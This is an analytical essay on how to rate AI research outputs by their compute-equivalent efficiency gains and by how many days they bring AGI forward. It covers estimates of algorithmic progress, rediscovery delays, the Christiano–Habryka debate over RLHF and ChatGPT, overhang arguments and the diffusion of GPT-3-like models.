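The lower estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' analysis of 231 models. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so it fell by a factor of a little under 3 each year. They extrapolated this to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but acknowledged that they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

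A successor used benchmarks instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to deal with the fact that most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. They combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then assumed that

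capability = k·log(compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimate leans heavily on k: one family of four models gives 4 times a year, another gives 5 and a third gives 20.

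The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. For each of several levels of a benchmark index, the post draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median slope is 16× per year, and the mean is 60× when weighted by the author's judgement.

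| Estimate | What it compares | Rise in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Their own small training runs, with each year's public recipe and data; benchmark scores | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Their own small training runs, extrapolated to the budgets of 2023; loss | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Published models from 2012 to 2023; loss | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The most capable models at each date; combined benchmarks | 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
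| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The models with the best methods for their compute at each date; combined benchmarks | 9× (range 3× to 40×) |
| MIRI | The cheapest models to reach each level, 2023 to 2025; a benchmark index | 16× to 60× |

Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Those based on loss cover only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, in which developers train the model to follow instructions or reason at length, and which has improved a lot since 2023. The estimates also depend on which models they include. MIRI tracks the model that reaches each level with the least compute, and that model's developer is catching up with a level that others have already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.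 According to Epoch AI, a distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the compute, a gain of more than 30-fold, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. But distillation can't produce a model better than the best available teacher, so this kind of gain may do little to bring AGI nearer. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate for a related reason, which is that the compute of the final training run is a misleading measure of the total compute behind such a model.

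MIRI's estimate and an alternative calculation in the "Rosetta Stone" paper come closest to measuring the same thing, since both track how the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls over time. Epoch AI gives the paper's central value as 10 times a year, with a range from 2 to 400. That is not far from MIRI's median of 16, given how few models define each line. Epoch AI illustrates the noise with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5 to the twelfth power, or more than 200 million times a year.

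Estimates of different things can also match by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers three estimates that fall between 3 and 4 times a year, and argues that two concern training efficiency while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates for lack of a better option, and acknowledges that none measures exactly the quantity needed.

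The 2024 estimate assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has objected that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. The lead author, Anson Ho, concedes in Epoch AI's review that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Gundlach and colleagues add that the rate depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as compute budgets grow, but only because transformers benefit more from scale. Their gain over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

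*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best accuracy that developers could get from a given amount of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 models and six benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models also held for later ones, which is hard to reconcile with the highest rates. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. A method that improves mathematical reasoning could therefore have a large gain on one test and almost none on another.

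Ho's own best guess in Epoch AI's review is a gain of about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The MIRI post forecasts a gain of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Because these intervals are so wide, it is safer to compare a method's gain with the gains of other methods, measured in the same way, than with the pace of the field.

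### Code and datasets

Most of these estimates measure compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. That suits a new architecture, but much valuable code makes the hardware do the same number of operations faster. FlashAttention is the standard example. To calculate attention, a transformer needs a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the text. A straightforward program writes the table to the processor's main memory and reads it back, which takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's fast memory, and gets the same result. Gundlach and colleagues note that it saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. A rating based on FLOP would therefore give it a gain of 1, meaning no improvement.

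For code, then, the gain should be a ratio of processor hours or of money at equal performance, calculated over the whole training run. If attention takes 30% of the time and a library makes it three times as fast, the run takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the old time, so the gain is again 1.25. This figure holds only for the hardware and text length tested. Attention takes a larger share of the time when texts are long, so the library would have a higher gain for a developer who trains on whole books than for one who trains on short messages. The baseline should be the fastest code already available, which is often another library.

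Counting only FLOP can also undervalue code that saves memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a simple implementation of attention residuals had to store three times as much intermediate data for each block of the language model. The developers avoided this by recalculating some of the data when they needed it. Code like this uses slightly more arithmetic, so its gain in FLOP would be below 1, but some developers could not have used the method without it.

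Patel and Han argue that research on models has mostly contributed by making larger amounts of compute usable. Larger runs tend to exhaust memory, take impossibly long, or become unstable. In their view, work such as FlashAttention mattered more for making these runs possible than for saving compute. If they are right, rating methods by the compute they save will undervalue the engineering that the largest models depend on.

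The measure suits datasets better, provided that the assessor compares them on benchmarks. Losses on two different datasets are not comparable, because some text is easier to predict. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The oldest dataset in their study, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest, UltraFineWeb, uses a trained filter to select useful text from the web as a whole. The gain from the dataset was 12.0, more than three times the gain from the recipes, so a paper on filtering text may deserve a higher rating than many papers on architecture. Beren Millidge takes the same view of the field as a whole in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

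A dataset can rate poorly because of the choice of benchmark, though. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText in this study. Patel and Han were not surprised, since their test questions are in ordinary English and much of the Pile is not. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without harm and need more text than a strict filter leaves.

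### When equal loss is not equal capability

Loss is an average over every word in a text, and most words are easy to guess, so a model could get much better at arithmetic while its loss hardly changed. When the AliceAI developers tested attention residuals on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, the loss fell by only about 0.017, but scores rose by 4.9 points on a test of school mathematics and by about 3 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A reader who saw only the loss might have dismissed the method. A similar drop in loss from another method might not bring the same gains.

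Benchmarks are closer to what people mean by capability, but developers can train for them. Epoch AI suspects that this inflates the measured rates only slightly, because models generalise to some extent. For rating progress towards AGI, the best choice is probably a broad set of tests like the one in the "Rosetta Stone" paper, which averages out much of a method's luck with any single test. A single overall score still misses some differences. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's models did better at coding and worse with images than their overall capability predicted.

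The measure fails when a method achieves something that more compute would not. If the old method levels off below the required performance, no amount of compute is enough, so the ratio has no finite value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that better algorithms can bring qualitatively new capabilities as well as efficiency. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a user requests, may be an example. Gundlach and colleagues list it among the methods that make models more useful without making pre-training more efficient.

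Some methods that seem to add a new ability can still be given a ratio. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, looked like a new kind of ability when they appeared in 2024. Epoch AI puts the gain of the early ones at roughly 10 on tests of science and mathematics, though they use much more compute for each answer. If the old method scores zero at every size anyone has tried, an assessor can still report a lower bound. For example, if the new method succeeds with 1 unit of compute and the old one fails with 1,000, the gain is more than 1,000. This is crude, but it keeps the most important methods in the ratings even when their exact gain is unknown.

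### Who can measure at the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs, and their largest transformer had 29 million parameters. They extrapolated from these results over roughly five orders of magnitude to the compute budgets of 2023. They estimated that all innovations since the LSTM gave a total gain of 3,360 times, but the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction. An academic group can do little to reduce this uncertainty, because it would have to pay for the large runs that the extrapolation replaces.

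The problem is worst for the outputs that matter most. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article by a member of Sanderson's team, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Researchers inside the companies have the same difficulty. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

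Outsiders also don't know the right baseline. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs by a factor of up to 61 between developers, while the improvements they all shared raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5 over the whole period studied. A method with a 1.5-fold gain over the best public recipe may not help a company that found something equivalent two years ago. The company could measure the gain over its own recipe with fairly little extra work, since it tests new methods before every large run, but publishing the result would tell its competitors which methods to try.

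## Rating by timeline shortening

The compute-equivalent gain measures how much a method helps a developer who uses it, but people who worry about acceleration usually want to know how much sooner the method will make AGI arrive. Timeline shortening is the expected arrival date without an output minus the expected date with it. In principle, it puts every kind of output on one scale, including a product launch that saves no compute but persuades investors to spend more.

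So far, researchers seem to have used the measure mainly for rough guesses. One concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He calls this a wild guess, but thinks it puts him among the 100 people who were accelerating AI the most.

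### The simplest model

Suppose that AGI arrives when the largest training run reaches a fixed amount of effective compute, T. Effective compute is E today and grows by a factor of g each year, so after t years it is E·g^t. AGI arrives when this equals T, which gives

t = ln(T/E) / ln(g).

A method with a compute-equivalent gain of G multiplies effective compute by G, so the field starts from G·E instead of E. The arrival time becomes ln(T/(G·E)) / ln(g). Subtracting the second time from the first leaves

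shortening = ln(G) / ln(g) years.

T and E both drop out, so in this model an assessor doesn't need to know how much compute AGI requires or how far away it is.

Suppose physical compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so that g is 15. A method with a gain of 1.25 then brings AGI forward by 0.082 years, or 30 days. If efficiency grows 6-fold instead, g is 30 and the shift is 24 days. If spending on compute stopped growing and only efficiency improved, at 3-fold a year, the same method would bring AGI forward by 74 days.

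| Gain | Only efficiency grows (g = 3) | g = 15 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32 days | 13 days | 10 days |
| 1.25 | 74 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| 2 | 230 days | 93 days | 74 days |
| 7.2 (the transformer, by one estimate) | 656 days | 266 days | 212 days |

The faster the field moves, the less a given gain shortens the timeline, because the field would have made the same progress sooner without it. Because the formula uses a logarithm, errors in its inputs change the result fairly little. Published estimates of the yearly rise in efficiency range from 1.57-fold to 60-fold, but if compute grows 5-fold a year, the shift for a 1.25-fold gain only varies from 40 days to 14.

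### What the formula leaves out

In this model, AGI is a matter of scale. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, extra effective compute won't be enough, and a method that halves the cost of training might not change the date. A paper that supplied the missing idea could bring AGI forward by years without saving any compute.

The gain must also hold in the training run that produces AGI. At g = 15, the optimizers whose gain fell from 1.4 to 1.1 in larger models would be worth 45 days at a gain of 1.4 but 13 days at 1.1. A later invention can also make a method redundant. If someone finds an excellent way to improve a component, but developers remove that component from their models two years later, the improvement contributes nothing by the time AGI arrives, except through what people learned from it.

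Only the developer who reaches AGI first has to use the method, and in this model it doesn't matter when that developer adopts it. A paper published ten years before AGI has the same shift as an equally good one published a year before. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that a small early advance can have a large effect later because progress compounds. If growth is exponential, though, the lead grows in absolute size but not in time. A field that is 25% ahead today will still be 25% ahead in ten years, and at a steady g of 15 that lead is still worth 30 days.

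Compounding matters for an output that raises the rate of progress, so an early release is worth more. Such outputs include tools that help researchers work faster and results that attract people and money. If the whole field moves faster by a fraction x for the remaining R years, AGI arrives R·x/(1 + x) years sooner. A 1% speedup saves 36 days if AGI is ten years away, but less than four days if it is one year away.

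The rate may already be changing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. If the whole field had doubled its pace, a gain of 1.25 would be worth about 15 days instead of 30.

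METR also guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI itself, so a better method also brings forward the models that speed up the field. If the pace of progress depends only on how much effective compute the field has reached, the field with the method goes through the same stages as the field without it, a fixed number of days earlier. That shift is the time the field would have needed, at its pace around the release date, to achieve the same improvement by other means. A gain released today would then still be worth 15 days, even though AI will have made the field faster by the time AGI arrives. In reality it is worth somewhat less, because chip factories take years to build however good the algorithms are.

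### If somebody else would have found it

The formula compares a field that has the method with one that never gets it, but another group would usually have found the method after some delay, d.

In the simplest model, a method brings AGI forward by the full 30 days only if nobody else would have found it before AGI. Suppose instead that another group would have published it six months later, and that AGI is five years away. For those six months, developers have 25% more effective compute than they would have had. After that they have the same amount either way, so AGI arrives on the same day.

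This is too hard on the authors, because researchers build on one another's results. During the six months, somebody may use the method to discover the next one. In the extreme case, all later work depends on the method and has to wait for it. Without the first paper the whole field would then run six months late, so the shift is equal to d. Most cases fall somewhere in between. If a fraction p of the field's progress during the delay depends on having the method, then

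shortening = p·d.

If 5% of the field depends on an output (p) and nobody else would have produced it for six months (d), it shortens the timeline by nine days. If half the field depends on it and nobody else would have produced it for a year, it shortens the timeline by six months.

There is a good deal of evidence that d is often short. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their papers for the telephone on the same day. Newton worked out calculus about ten years before Leibniz. In AI, students replicated GPT-2 within months, and several groups published variants of attention residuals in 2026.

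A list of repeated discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. But many of those single discoveries might have been repeated if they had been kept secret. Once a method is public, nobody has a reason to invent it again, so d usually remains unknown. The best data are probably inside companies that keep their methods secret, where staff may learn years later that a competitor had found the same one.

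Some simple ideas also take a long time to spread. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having a model write out its reasoning. By Conjecture's account, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it became widely known, and companies then began training models to do it. If so, d can be long even for an idea that takes almost no effort to try. How much the delay slowed the field is less clear and depends on p.

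It is hard to agree on d even with hindsight, as the debate over RLHF shows. In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, points out that no company focused on capabilities except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT appeared. He doesn't count Anthropic because much of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replies that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believes built ChatGPT, would have set up RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka doubts that this is independent evidence either, since he thinks Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial development.

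In his reply, Christiano considers substitutes as well as rediscovery. A method matters little if another would have worked nearly as well, even if nobody else would ever have found the first. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead of using RLHF. He also says that an OpenAI model trained with RLHF showed real but modest differences from its predecessor, which was trained without it. Habryka points to Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he considers it commercially unviable. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Another commenter blames poor training, since earlier models without RLHF did not share some of Sydney's faults. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the models may have differed in other ways.

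For most methods, d and p are probably both small. A slightly better optimizer, for example, appears in a crowded area and little of the next year's research requires it, so its shift is close to zero, however large its compute-equivalent gain. The transformer's shift is more likely to be close to d, because so much later work depended on it. Christiano argues that research can be important even if someone else would have done it later, because the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

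### From money to days

The same exchange contains an unusually explicit attempt to convert a release into days of timeline shortening. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought this total varied by about half from year to year, and that successful products accounted for half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which he found reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years.

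Christiano had objected to the $10 billion but was willing to accept it once he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. An extra $10 billion is only 2% to 5% of the total. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He estimated one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka expected the money drawn in by ChatGPT to go more directly into AGI research than most AI spending does, so he guessed that each dollar would have three to five times the usual effect. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much fiercer.

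The two estimates differ by a factor of about four to eight, which is fairly close for a quantity that neither man could measure. The disagreement is about how much of the new money went to companies trying to build AGI, and whether those companies would have raised it a few months later anyway. Someone could settle it by investigating both questions.

### What a full model would need

A more careful estimate requires a model of the whole field, such as the one maintained by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model predicts when effective compute will reach the amount this milestone requires.

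Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain how they set that amount. They originally relied on METR's time horizons, which give the length of the coding tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. They now think this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. People also disagree about how quickly horizons will lengthen as effective compute grows, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They have therefore added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

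The group prefers the uplift method, which estimates how long it takes for the uplift minus 1 to double. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the uplift minus 1 is 0.5. Engineers are 2 times as fast after one doubling, 3 times after two, and 5 times after three. The group extrapolates until the uplift is high enough for an Automated Coder.

To rate a paper, an assessor could run a model like this twice, first with the paper included. The second run would leave out the paper's compute-equivalent gain until the date when another group would have found the method. It would also remove the research that depended on the paper and any investment the paper attracted. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, the assessor would repeat the pair of runs many times, varying the inputs between pairs but not within them. The shift would be the average difference between the two dates in each pair.

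Much of this would be straightforward, but she would still have to guess the inputs that matter most, which are d, the share of later work that depended on the paper, and the amount of investment that followed from it. The model does account better for feedback, such as AI speeding up its own development, and for limits on chips and money.

If there is any chance that AGI never arrives, the average arrival date is infinite, and the difference between two such averages is undefined. The assessor can use the median date instead, or include only runs in which AGI arrives. The choice affects the result, because the second option leaves out runs in which AGI would never arrive without the paper.

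### Disagreement about the date

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In November 2026, all the forecasters behind Lifland and colleagues' update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. At this milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported median AGI dates of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

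The gap exists partly because automating AI research is a narrower achievement than AGI, which by the Institute's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute also ran its survey in April and May, before METR published its estimate. But definitions and timing can hardly explain a gap of twenty years, since the AI Futures forecasters would then have to expect a very long wait between automated AI research and AGI.

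People who follow the same news also disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's estimate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. By contrast, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months and finds that most were too slow. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

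Individual forecasts are unstable too. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he considered one likely in 2027. Each revision was at least ten times as large as the 30 days that a gain of 1.25 corresponds to.

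A 30-day shift can be meaningful even if the date of AGI is uncertain by far more than that. Someone who can't say within three hours when a train will arrive may still know that skipping a five-minute stop will make it five minutes earlier, because any other delays will happen either way. An error in the date of AGI largely cancels out in the same way. But skipping the stop saves no time if the train then has to wait at a red signal further down the line, and an AI method doesn't bring AGI any closer if progress later has to wait for new power stations. Uncertainty about the date therefore matters much less than uncertainty about what will hold the field back just before AGI.

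A distant date also changes the inputs. Compute can't grow 5-fold a year until 2047, since twenty years at that rate would multiply it about 95 trillion times. If growth slows, the same gain equals more days of compute growth. But a distant date gives other people more time to find the method. For an ordinary paper, this second effect is probably stronger, so someone who expects AGI in 2047 should usually expect a smaller shift from it than someone who expects AGI next year.

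### Disagreement about the destination

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is only as clear as its definition of AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term's popularity creates an "illusion of consensus", a false impression that people who use it share a goal. They distinguish eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle, and whether its performance surprises people. They also argue that definitions of AGI contain value judgements. For example, OpenAI's definition refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think it contentious to prioritise economic value when setting research goals.

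This matters much less for a method that reduces the compute needed for all training than for an output that helps with only some abilities, such as a dataset of office tasks. In the simplest model, the method shortens the timeline by the same amount whether AGI requires a little more compute or a lot more.

The vagueness of AGI also makes progress towards it easy to exaggerate. Google DeepMind called AlphaGeometry, a system that solves difficult geometry problems, a milestone towards AGI. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, reply that logic programs from the 1950s onwards could already prove the theorems of Euclidean geometry, and that a very fast geometry machine is still far from AGI. They also re-examined a well-known claim that language models learn a map of the world. The claim rests on researchers being able to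 read the coordinates of places from a model's internal activity. Altmeyer and colleagues fed noisy coordinates mixed with random data into a small untrained network and could still recover a rough map from its activity, so an assessor who took such a map as a sign of approaching AGI would have rated an untrained network highly.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer researchers to pursue several specific goals, and the same advice works for ratings. The date of an Automated Coder is better defined than the date of AGI, and a company could at least tell whether it had built one. A rating based on that date would measure progress towards automated software engineering. Critics could accept this as a real quantity while disputing whether it has much to do with general intelligence.

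### Shifts that cannot be checked or added

Nobody will ever observe a shift in the timeline, but the inputs used to estimate it are easier to check. A laboratory can measure a method's gain at several scales, and can sometimes find out when a competitor made the same discovery. If these checks go well, they give some reason to trust the estimate, but they never test the whole calculation.

Adding up the shifts from different outputs can also give the wrong total. Suppose two methods work only in combination and together bring AGI forward by a year. Removing either one would delay AGI by a year, so each has a shift of a year. The shifts add up to two years, but removing both methods would delay AGI by only one. If the methods are substitutes, developers who lose one can use the other, so each has a shift of zero, even though removing both would delay AGI by a year.

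Christiano raised a similar objection to the $10 billion credited to ChatGPT. He argued that if GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips, Microsoft's willingness to invest and everything else that mattered each received credit on that scale, the total would far exceed the variation in AI investment. He later conceded part of the point. The variances of independent influences add, so 100 independent influences of $10 billion each could produce a standard deviation of $100 billion in investment (100 × 10² = 100²).

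A researcher deciding whether to publish one paper needs to know only the difference that paper makes, given what other people are doing. A funder who supports fifty projects can't add up fifty such differences, and would have to estimate the effect of removing all the projects together. Dividing the credit fairly among them is a separate problem.

Rankings are more robust than the estimates in days. In the simplest model, a gain of 2 always shifts the date 3.1 times as much as a gain of 1.25, whatever the value of g, so two people whose AGI forecasts differ by twenty years could still agree about which method matters more. But ranking by compute-equivalent gain gives the same order, so converting gains into days adds nothing when comparing only methods. The conversion becomes useful when an assessor includes rediscovery or compares a method with an output that speeds progress by attracting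 money. The ranking then depends on p, d and guesses about investors, which don't cancel out. For example, a method with a gain of 1.25 that nobody else was working on could rank above one with a gain of 2 that three groups were about to publish.

### Whether an earlier date is the harm

This section has so far used an earlier AGI date as a proxy for harm. Some people who worry about AGI argue that faster progress now can reduce the danger because it uses up an overhang, the gap between what people could do with existing technology and what they have done with it. If developers leave the gap open, somebody may close it suddenly later, when systems are more powerful.

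Christiano argues that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He would also prefer that training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers who start from a lower level of spending can increase it faster. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close enough to the dangerous ones to show the problems clearly. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

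A hypothetical button that gave the field five years of progress at once and then halted all research for five years would leave the arrival date of AGI unchanged, and people would have five extra years to study advanced systems. Pressing it would be an easy choice for someone worried about safety. Real outputs come without the halt, so closing a gap early is harmless in the same way only if somebody would almost certainly have closed it later, and if closing it now leads nobody to invest more or discover more. On Habryka's account, ChatGPT failed the second condition badly because it started a race. If the gap is the only thing still delaying AGI, closing it early brings AGI forward by the whole length of the delay.

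Conjecture rejects the overhang argument and thinks a merely plausible argument doesn't justify advancing capabilities. It adds that no clear line separates closing an overhang from discovering a new capability. This seems right for chain-of-thought prompting, which showed what models could already do and also gave companies something new to train. But without a clear line, it is also harder to be sure that a particular release was a mistake.

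Timeline shortening already accounts for part of the overhang argument, because if progress now slows progress later, AGI arrives only slightly earlier. But the measure leaves out the pace of the final years. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* doubts that the arrival date is the most important effect of AI research. The commenter gives more weight to the time between understanding roughly how to build AGI and having a strongly superintelligent system, and guesses that each doubling of that time could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future.

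A rating could account for this by using two dates, that of the first clear warning and that of AGI. If an output brings the warning forward by w and AGI forward by a, the time between them grows by w − a. A product that alerted governments six months sooner and brought AGI forward by one month would give them five more months to prepare. A secret method that saved compute and alerted nobody would reduce the time to prepare by as much as it brought AGI forward.

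Evaluations of what models can do are an obvious case where w might exceed a. Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues that publishing such information significantly reduces risk, even though it may increase investment in AI. Later that year, Open Philanthropy was considering grants for this kind of work. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the programme, expected the grants to shorten timelines but thought the benefits were greater. To check that she wasn't just more optimistic than her colleagues, she asked 47 experienced people working on existential risk from AI. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (Cotra, 2023) reports that 30 replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. More than a third of the 30 felt torn or found the question complicated.

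Cotra didn't ask anyone to estimate the shortening in days, and it isn't obvious that estimates would have helped. Habryka leaned positive, but thought that a $5 million training run on game environments would be bad, while runs under about $1 million would probably be good. An estimate would have been useful there. Nate Soares had no idea whether the grants would do good. He doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding if evaluations revealed dangerous capabilities, so he was questioning the value of w, however small a might be.

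It may also matter which days are lost. Christiano thinks that bringing a ChatGPT-like awakening forward by a week did no major harm, partly because so little work to reduce AI risk was happening in a typical week of 2018. If the field goes through the same stages a week sooner, the missing week comes from the quiet period before the awakening, and researchers still have just as much time with each later generation of models. This reasoning applies to safety research that depends on having those models, but not to anything that takes a fixed amount of calendar time, such as training new researchers or passing a law. A parliament that needs three years to pass a law will have one week less before AGI, whether the field lost that week in 2018 or in 2026.

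## How an output speeds up other developers

To estimate how many days an output brings AGI forward, an assessor has to guess how much of the field's later work depends on it. Past releases provide some evidence for this guess. Diffusion, the spread of a method or model from its originator to other developers, can be described with three numbers: the time from release to the first replication, the number of developers who adopt the output, and the time it saves each of them.

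A rating should be based on how much time a release saved other developers, which depends on what each would have done without it. This is hard to infer from how many developers followed and when, though both are easy to record. A rival may match a result within a month because the release helped, or because the rival had nearly finished the same work. A gap of two years can mean that the release revealed little, or that hardly anyone could afford to copy it.

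How much a release speeds up progress towards AGI depends on whose time it saves as well as how much. Suppose it saves two months for each of 100 university groups and two weeks for one leading company. The universities save nearly 17 years in total, but if the company will be the one to build AGI, its two weeks probably matter more. The universities' time matters mainly to the extent that they discover something the company can use.

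### What other developers gain

Papers, code and weights each save other developers some work. A release also shows that a result is possible, which can save them more. Suppose a company has five ideas for a better model, only one of which works, and needs a year to test each. If it tests them in random order, it will spend an average of two years on failures before it reaches the right one. A rival who shows that this idea works can save the company those two years without publishing any details.

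Knowledge of what a model can do is the hardest kind to withhold. A developer can sell access to a model while keeping its weights and training method secret, but it can't show customers what the model does without also showing competitors.

The attention an output gets mostly affects people who will never read the paper, such as executives and investors. A striking product can persuade them to give a research team chips they had previously refused it, even if the product teaches the team nothing.

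### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, is the most detailed attempt to separate these channels. It covers language models from 2020 to 2022 and traces what happened after OpenAI published GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, in May 2020. Cottier did most of the research between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT, so his findings describe a smaller and more open industry than today's.

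Cottier wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. The others included DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, Google's PaLM, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B from the independent collective EleutherAI, and BLOOM from a research collaboration called BigScience. Seven of the nine were "GPT-3-like", meaning roughly that they had a similar design and purpose and were at least about as capable. The other two were weaker, but he included them because they were interesting for other reasons.

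The first replication of GPT-3 took either seven months or 23, depending on whether developing a better model counts as replication. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication. The first deliberate replication to succeed was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, which Cottier counts as 23 months. He required a replication to have the same architecture and score within 2% of the original, and OPT-175B only just qualified. EleutherAI had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed.

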